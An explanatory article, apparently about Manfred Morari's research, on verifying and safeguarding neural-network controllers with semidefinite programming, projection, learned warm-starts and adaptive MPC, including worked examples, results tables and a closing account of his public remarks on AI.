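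The researchers looked for a square region that the plant's state would never leave once inside. They only had to check one step, because if every state in the square leads to a state in the square, the plant stays there at all later steps. The largest square they found was small, reaching 0.65 either side of zero, compared with 5 for the plant's limits. Part of that difference arises because the plant's commands are too weak to bring it back from some of the permitted states.

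*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), also co-written by Morari, instead follows the loop through time. The method describes a set of possible starting states with quadratic inequalities, then adds the ReLU conditions, including those for two extra layers that keep commands within the actuators' limits. A semidefinite program then finds a small polygon or ellipsoid that is certain to contain every possible next state, and this shape becomes the starting set for the next step. Each shape is a little too big, and the excess can build up, so the method works best over short periods.

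They tested the method on two neural networks that had learned from MPC. The first had hidden layers of 10 and 5 units and controlled a plant whose state consisted of a position and a velocity. For every starting position between 2.5 and 3 and every starting velocity between −0.25 and 0.25, the method proved that both would be within 0.25 of zero after six steps and that the plant would stay within its limits. The second had two layers of 32 units and controlled a simulated quadrotor. According to Hu and colleagues, the method verified that the quadrotor would reach a target region within one second from a small set of starting states near the edge of its permitted space.

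The theory covers only linear plants, so the researchers made the quadrotor's equations linear by treating the tangents of its tilt angles as commands. The proofs apply to these equations, which a real quadrotor won't match exactly. This raises the robust control question again. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) addressed it by allowing for uncertainty in the plant's motion. It also replaced the semidefinite program with a linear one that needs less computation, and obtained better results by dividing the starting set into smaller parts.

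### Larger networks

The main objection to all of this is the computing time it requires. A conventional semidefinite method works with a table that has an entry for every pair of units, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, so ten times as many units take about a thousand times as long. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit at about 10,000 units, even with the best solvers and special hardware. In 2019, Morari and his co-authors had already listed limited scalability among the drawbacks of semidefinite programs.

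Verifiers for bigger networks mostly use bound propagation, which encloses each unit between two straight lines and passes these bounds from layer to layer. It is fast and works well when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. It does badly when the limit applies to the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares. The allowed images then form a ball, but bound propagation computes its bounds for the box around that ball. With *n* numbers in an image, the corners of the box are √*n* times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, *n* is 3,072 and the corners are about 55 times as far away.

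Chiu and colleagues at the University of Illinois used semidefinite programming on paper to derive a better straight-line limit for the ball. An ordinary bound propagation program can use this limit, which adds one parameter per layer, whereas a conventional semidefinite method needs *n*² for a layer of *n* units. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters. Their program proved that the network would classify 63.5% of the pictures correctly whatever the attacker did within the permitted limit, and took 73 seconds per picture. Three leading bound propagation programs proved this for 2.5%, 5.0% and 6.0% of the pictures, and took up to 289 seconds. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, the crude method that was off by a factor of two on the small network, proved it for 47.5% and took almost no time.

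This answers the objection well for image classifiers, though it gives up the full semidefinite program. The objection remains open for closed loops, where errors from one step carry over into the next.

Lipschitz bounds have seen similar progress. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang et al. rewrote the problem so that it could be solved for large networks for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still reports severe difficulties with deep and wide networks, and finds that semidefinite methods in general scale much less well than multiplying the bounds for each layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) nevertheless calls semidefinite programming a leading efficient method and uses it as the main point of comparison. Large language models have billions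 of parameters, about a thousand or more times as many as the CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Writing down what to prove

Another obstacle, besides size, is that someone must state which inputs a safety proof should cover and which outputs are acceptable. An engineer can usually do this for a valve or a quadrotor, since the inputs are measurements with known ranges and the outputs are commands with known limits.

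Image classifiers are harder. The usual requirement is that the right class keeps the highest score for every image in a small ball around a given picture, but people want the classifier to recognise whatever a person would. A picture shifted sideways by a few pixels looks the same to a person but can lie far outside the ball.

It is hard to see what statement one would prove about a language model's honesty. The inputs are text, and inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that ought to reverse many answers. A list of permitted sentences can't separate honest answers from dishonest ones, because the same sentence can be honest in one situation and a lie in another, depending on the facts and on what the model has learned about them. A developer could train a second network to score answers for honesty and then try to prove that the score stays high. But the proof would only be about the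 score, so a lie that the second network rated as honest would pass. A faster solver wouldn't help without an inequality that means "honest".

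## Tests of learning-based control, and what Morari says about AI

An engineer who can't prove that a neural network is safe may still be able to use it if something else checks its commands before they reach the plant. Morari worked on this idea at Penn alongside verification. Neural networks were attractive for their speed, since a compact ReLU network could replace an explicit MPC table that was too big to store.

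### Correcting the network's command

Chen, Saulnier and colleagues (2018), in *Approximating Explicit Model Predictive Control Using Constrained Neural Networks*, with Morari as a co-author, trained such a network and added a final step that moves its command into an allowed set. Choosing the set takes some care, because a command can respect every limit now and still make a violation unavoidable later. Take the plant

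*x*⁺ = 2*x* + *u*,

where *u* must lie between −1 and 1 and *x* between −5 and 5. Left alone, the state doubles at every step. From 1.5, even the strongest correction, *u* = −1, only delays the trouble: the state goes to 2, 3, 5 and then 9. A controller can keep this plant within its limits for ever only if the state starts between −1 and 1. Engineers call this range the maximal control invariant set.

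The final step therefore selects the command closest to the network's output that respects the actuator's limits and keeps the next state inside the invariant set. At *x* = 0.8 the next state is 1.6 + *u*, so *u* has to be −0.6 or lower. If the network outputs −0.4, the plant receives −0.6. This step is a projection, and when the controller sets several commands at once, it becomes a small quadratic program.

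The projection guarantees that the plant respects its limits at every step, however badly the network is trained, but not that the plant ever settles. In the example, the weak command of −0.6 takes the state to 1, where the only allowed command is −1, so the state stays at 1 permanently. A command of −1 at the start would have taken the state to 0.6, and a second would have taken it to 0.2, from which the next command could bring it to zero. The guarantee also depends on the model. If the true factor is 2.01 instead of 2, the state moves from 1 to 1.01, and no permitted command can bring it back.

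Chen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee stability or measure how far their rule was from optimal. They also assumed that the invariant set could be computed. This is generally hard, and the standard algorithms may never finish.

Their network learned in two stages, without copying MPC's answers. It first learned to match a simple linear rule followed by the projection. The linear rule would be optimal if there were no limits. Reinforcement learning then improved it. The computer tried random variations on the network's commands, used the plant's equations to find which lowered the cost, and adjusted the network towards those.

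In the first simulation, the plant had a position and a velocity, and the exact MPC table had 439 regions. A network with only 16 hidden units came close to the optimal rule. The second had four states and two commands, and the researchers compared four methods from 1,000 random starting states:

| Method | Average extra cost | Worst extra cost | Starts with no feasible trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
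| Trained network, projected | 1.7% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Linear rule, projected | 2.4% | 55.9% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, projected | 8.4% | 89.8% | 0% |
| Wavelet approximation | 15.7% | 157.9% | 8.3% |

The wavelet approximation came from Morari's group at ETH. I think the second row's average is more interesting than its worst case, because the method involves no learning and averages only 0.7 percentage points behind the network.

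The projection accounted for most of the performance in ordinary cases. Training helped in the hard ones, where it cut the worst extra cost from 55.9% to 10.5%.

### Giving a solver a head start

*Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that sends a neural network's output to an optimization solver instead of the plant. This output is a complete plan containing every command and predicted state. The solver first repairs the plan so that it breaks no limits, then improves it step by step. Every intermediate plan also respects the limits, so the solver can stop before it reaches the best one.

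Morari and his co-authors proved that the solver may stop once its plan's cost exceeds the best possible by no more than the cost of the present state. Suppose that the best plan costs 100, of which the present state accounts for 10, and that the first command of the solver's current plan costs 2. The solver may accept a total of up to 110. The first step accounts for 12 of that, so the best plan from the new state costs at most 98. The best achievable cost has fallen although the plan wasn't optimal, and this steady fall makes the loop stable. The proof also needs a suitable cost and limits for the end of each plan. The solver can calculate an upper bound on the excess without finding the best cost.

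The largest of the four simulated plants was a chain of masses and springs with 36 states and nine commands. Planning 50 steps ahead gave 2,250 unknowns and 4,908 inequalities. Only 0.4% of randomly chosen states had a feasible plan, so collecting a million training examples by random sampling would have taken two and a half years. The researchers instead started from one feasible state and moved outwards in small steps, which produced 1.7 million examples in 5.2 hours.

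With the network's guess and early stopping, the solver needed 28 iterations on average, 58 times fewer than the 1,612 it needed when it started from nothing and ran until the plan was optimal. But a working controller rarely starts from nothing, since it has the plan from the previous step. Compared with a solver that reused this plan and also stopped early, the network halved the computing time, but performance over the whole run was 8.8% worse than optimal, compared with 0.6% for the reused plan. When both solvers ran until their plans were exactly optimal, the one with the network was 1.8 times slower. The gain therefore came from stopping at a rougher plan that was still good enough for the stability proof.

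In this scheme, a badly trained network slows the computation and somewhat reduces performance, but the limits still hold. This is better than trusting the network. The theorem guarantees that the solver will finish, but it may not finish before the next command is due. The theorem also assumes a linear plant with no disturbances.

### Guarantees without a correction step

Both methods need extra computing while the plant runs. Wu and Drgoňa (2026) try to avoid this in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*. They point out that a correction based only on the present step can spoil the rest of the trajectory, as the projection did in the example above.

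Differentiable predictive control trains a network by simulating it together with the plant and calculating how each weight affects the total cost. Like the 2018 method, it needs no solved MPC problems to copy. Wu and Drgoňa add a condition on the margin *h*, the distance left before a limit:

next *h* > (1 − η) × present *h*,

where η is above 0 and at most 1. With η = ½, the plant may use up less than half of its remaining margin at each step, so it never reaches the limit.

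Earlier guarantees for networks trained in advance were mostly probabilistic or depended on a correction during operation. Wu and Drgoňa derive a deterministic guarantee from a finite number of training samples. They assume Lipschitz bounds on the plant's equations and on the network, which let them extend a result from one state to nearby states. They also assume that from every permitted starting state, some sequence of commands satisfies the margin condition. The doubling plant does not meet this second assumption if its permitted states run from −5 to 5, because no sequence of commands can keep it in that range when it starts at 1.5, so an engineer would still have to find a smaller safe set first. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of training samples grew.

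Others have kept the projection and worked on the missing stability proof. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a projection to enforce the limits, and derives how wide and deep a network must be to approximate MPC with guaranteed closed-loop performance. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025), which cites both papers Morari co-wrote, aims to remove the network's errors near the target state.

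### Learning how large the disturbances are

Learning can also supply a controller with information instead of commands. *Adaptive Stochastic MPC under Unknown Noise Distribution* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller without a neural network. It starts with the plant's equations and the largest possible disturbance, and estimates from measurements how much the disturbances typically vary.

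This matters because MPC has to plan with a margin. If a disturbance can push the state by up to 1, a worst-case controller stays at least 1 away from the limit. If the limit only has to hold with probability *p*, a margin of

√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) × σ

is enough, where σ is the disturbance's standard deviation. This holds for any distribution with mean zero. The controller uses whichever margin is smaller, plus a fixed allowance for errors left over from earlier steps. It starts with the worst case and reduces the margin as its estimate of σ improves. With a probability that the engineer chooses in advance, the requirement holds at all time steps together.

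The test used a simulated DC-DC power converter. The worst-case controller could reach the first target but had no feasible plan for the second, which came after 100 steps. The adaptive controller reached both. Over 1,000 simulated runs, it crossed the relevant limit 0.32% of the time on the way to the first target and 3.92% on the way to the second. A controller that knew σ from the start did so 6.24% and 5.60% of the time. The cost-function values of these two controllers differed by less than 1%.

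The test's requirement was very loose, even though these violation rates look low. Each limit had to hold with a probability of only 20%. For this converter σ is about 0.44, so the formula gives a margin of 0.22 instead of the worst-case 1. At 80% it would give 0.88. Above roughly 84% it would give more than 1, so the controller would use the worst-case margin, and learning σ wouldn't help an engineer who wanted a limit to hold, say, 95% of the time.

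*Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) involves no learning. A slow planner steers a simple model of a robot, and a faster controller makes a detailed model follow it. The researchers calculate how far apart the two models can get, then keep the simple model that far from the walls. In a simulated maze with corridors at least 0.75 wide, the calculated maximum gap was 0.83 when the fast controller ran once a second, which left no room to plan. When it ran twice a second, the gap was at most 0.23, and the robot got through. The proof covers the robot's position only at the planner's time steps, which are one second apart.

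### Heating and cooling Swiss trains

*A Data-driven Predictive Control Architecture for Train Thermal Energy Management* (Aboudonia, Estermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the only test in this group on real equipment. It was done on regional trains of the Swiss Federal Railways, where heating and cooling use about 20% to 40% of the energy. The paper gives Morari's affiliation as ETH, not Penn.

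They fitted a linear formula to recorded data from eight coaches in early 2022 and four in July 2023. The formula predicts the temperature on each deck from recent temperatures, the weather, the train's speed and the number of passengers. On coaches left out of the fitting, its average error was at most 0.25 degrees over an hour. An MPC controller uses these predictions to adjust the target temperature every five minutes. It can change the target by up to two degrees either way, the same range the driver has. The existing equipment still does the heating and cooling.

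Each experiment compared two coaches of the same train, one with the new controller and one without. For safety, the trains were empty and stationary.

| Date in 2024 | Task | Energy saved | Average hourly temperature violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Cooling | 20.1% | 0.001 °C |
| 22 August | Cooling | 34.9% | 0.061 °C |
| 9 October | Cooling | 28.0% | 0.017 °C |
| 28 November | Heating | 11.7% | 0.040 °C |

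The savings came from letting the coach get warmer in summer and cooler in winter, within one degree of the usual target, which the existing controller aimed for. Simply aiming one degree higher on hot days might have saved much of the same energy, but the experiments didn't test this. They therefore show that the new controller works on a real train and saves energy, but not how much of the saving depends on prediction.

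The day with the largest saving also had the largest violations, because the researchers had set the controller to give more weight to energy that day. They excluded periods in some experiments when connections to the equipment dropped out. Passengers, opening doors and changes of direction will make the problem harder. Aboudonia and colleagues name occupied trains as a next step and say a fair comparison there will need a more rigorous method.

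### What Morari says about AI

Morari's public comments on AI cover much less ground than his technical work. The fullest written account of them is Control Global's 2026 Hall of Fame profile, in which editor Len Vermillion gives Morari's field at Penn as Learning for Dynamics and Control. The field's annual conference has the same name, usually shortened to L4DC, and Morari's adaptive MPC paper with Stamouli appeared there in 2022.

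The profile paraphrases Morari's views on AI and doesn't quote him. Vermillion reports his belief that engineering educators haven't yet worked out how to use AI effectively, although it is already transforming engineering education. Vermillion then writes that combining learning with model-based control will probably define the next era of research. That would fit Morari's recent papers, but the profile doesn't attribute the prediction to anyone.

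Morari's quotes in the profile are about control and the people who study it. He says that with MPC "you can easily deal with complications like multivariable systems, constraints and nonlinearities". He says of the future of process control, "We have to make sure we continue to attract the brightest minds", and describes an "explosion of interest" in courses and research at ETH. The profile contains nothing from him on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation, and his papers on keeping a plant within its limits aren't evidence of a view on those subjects.
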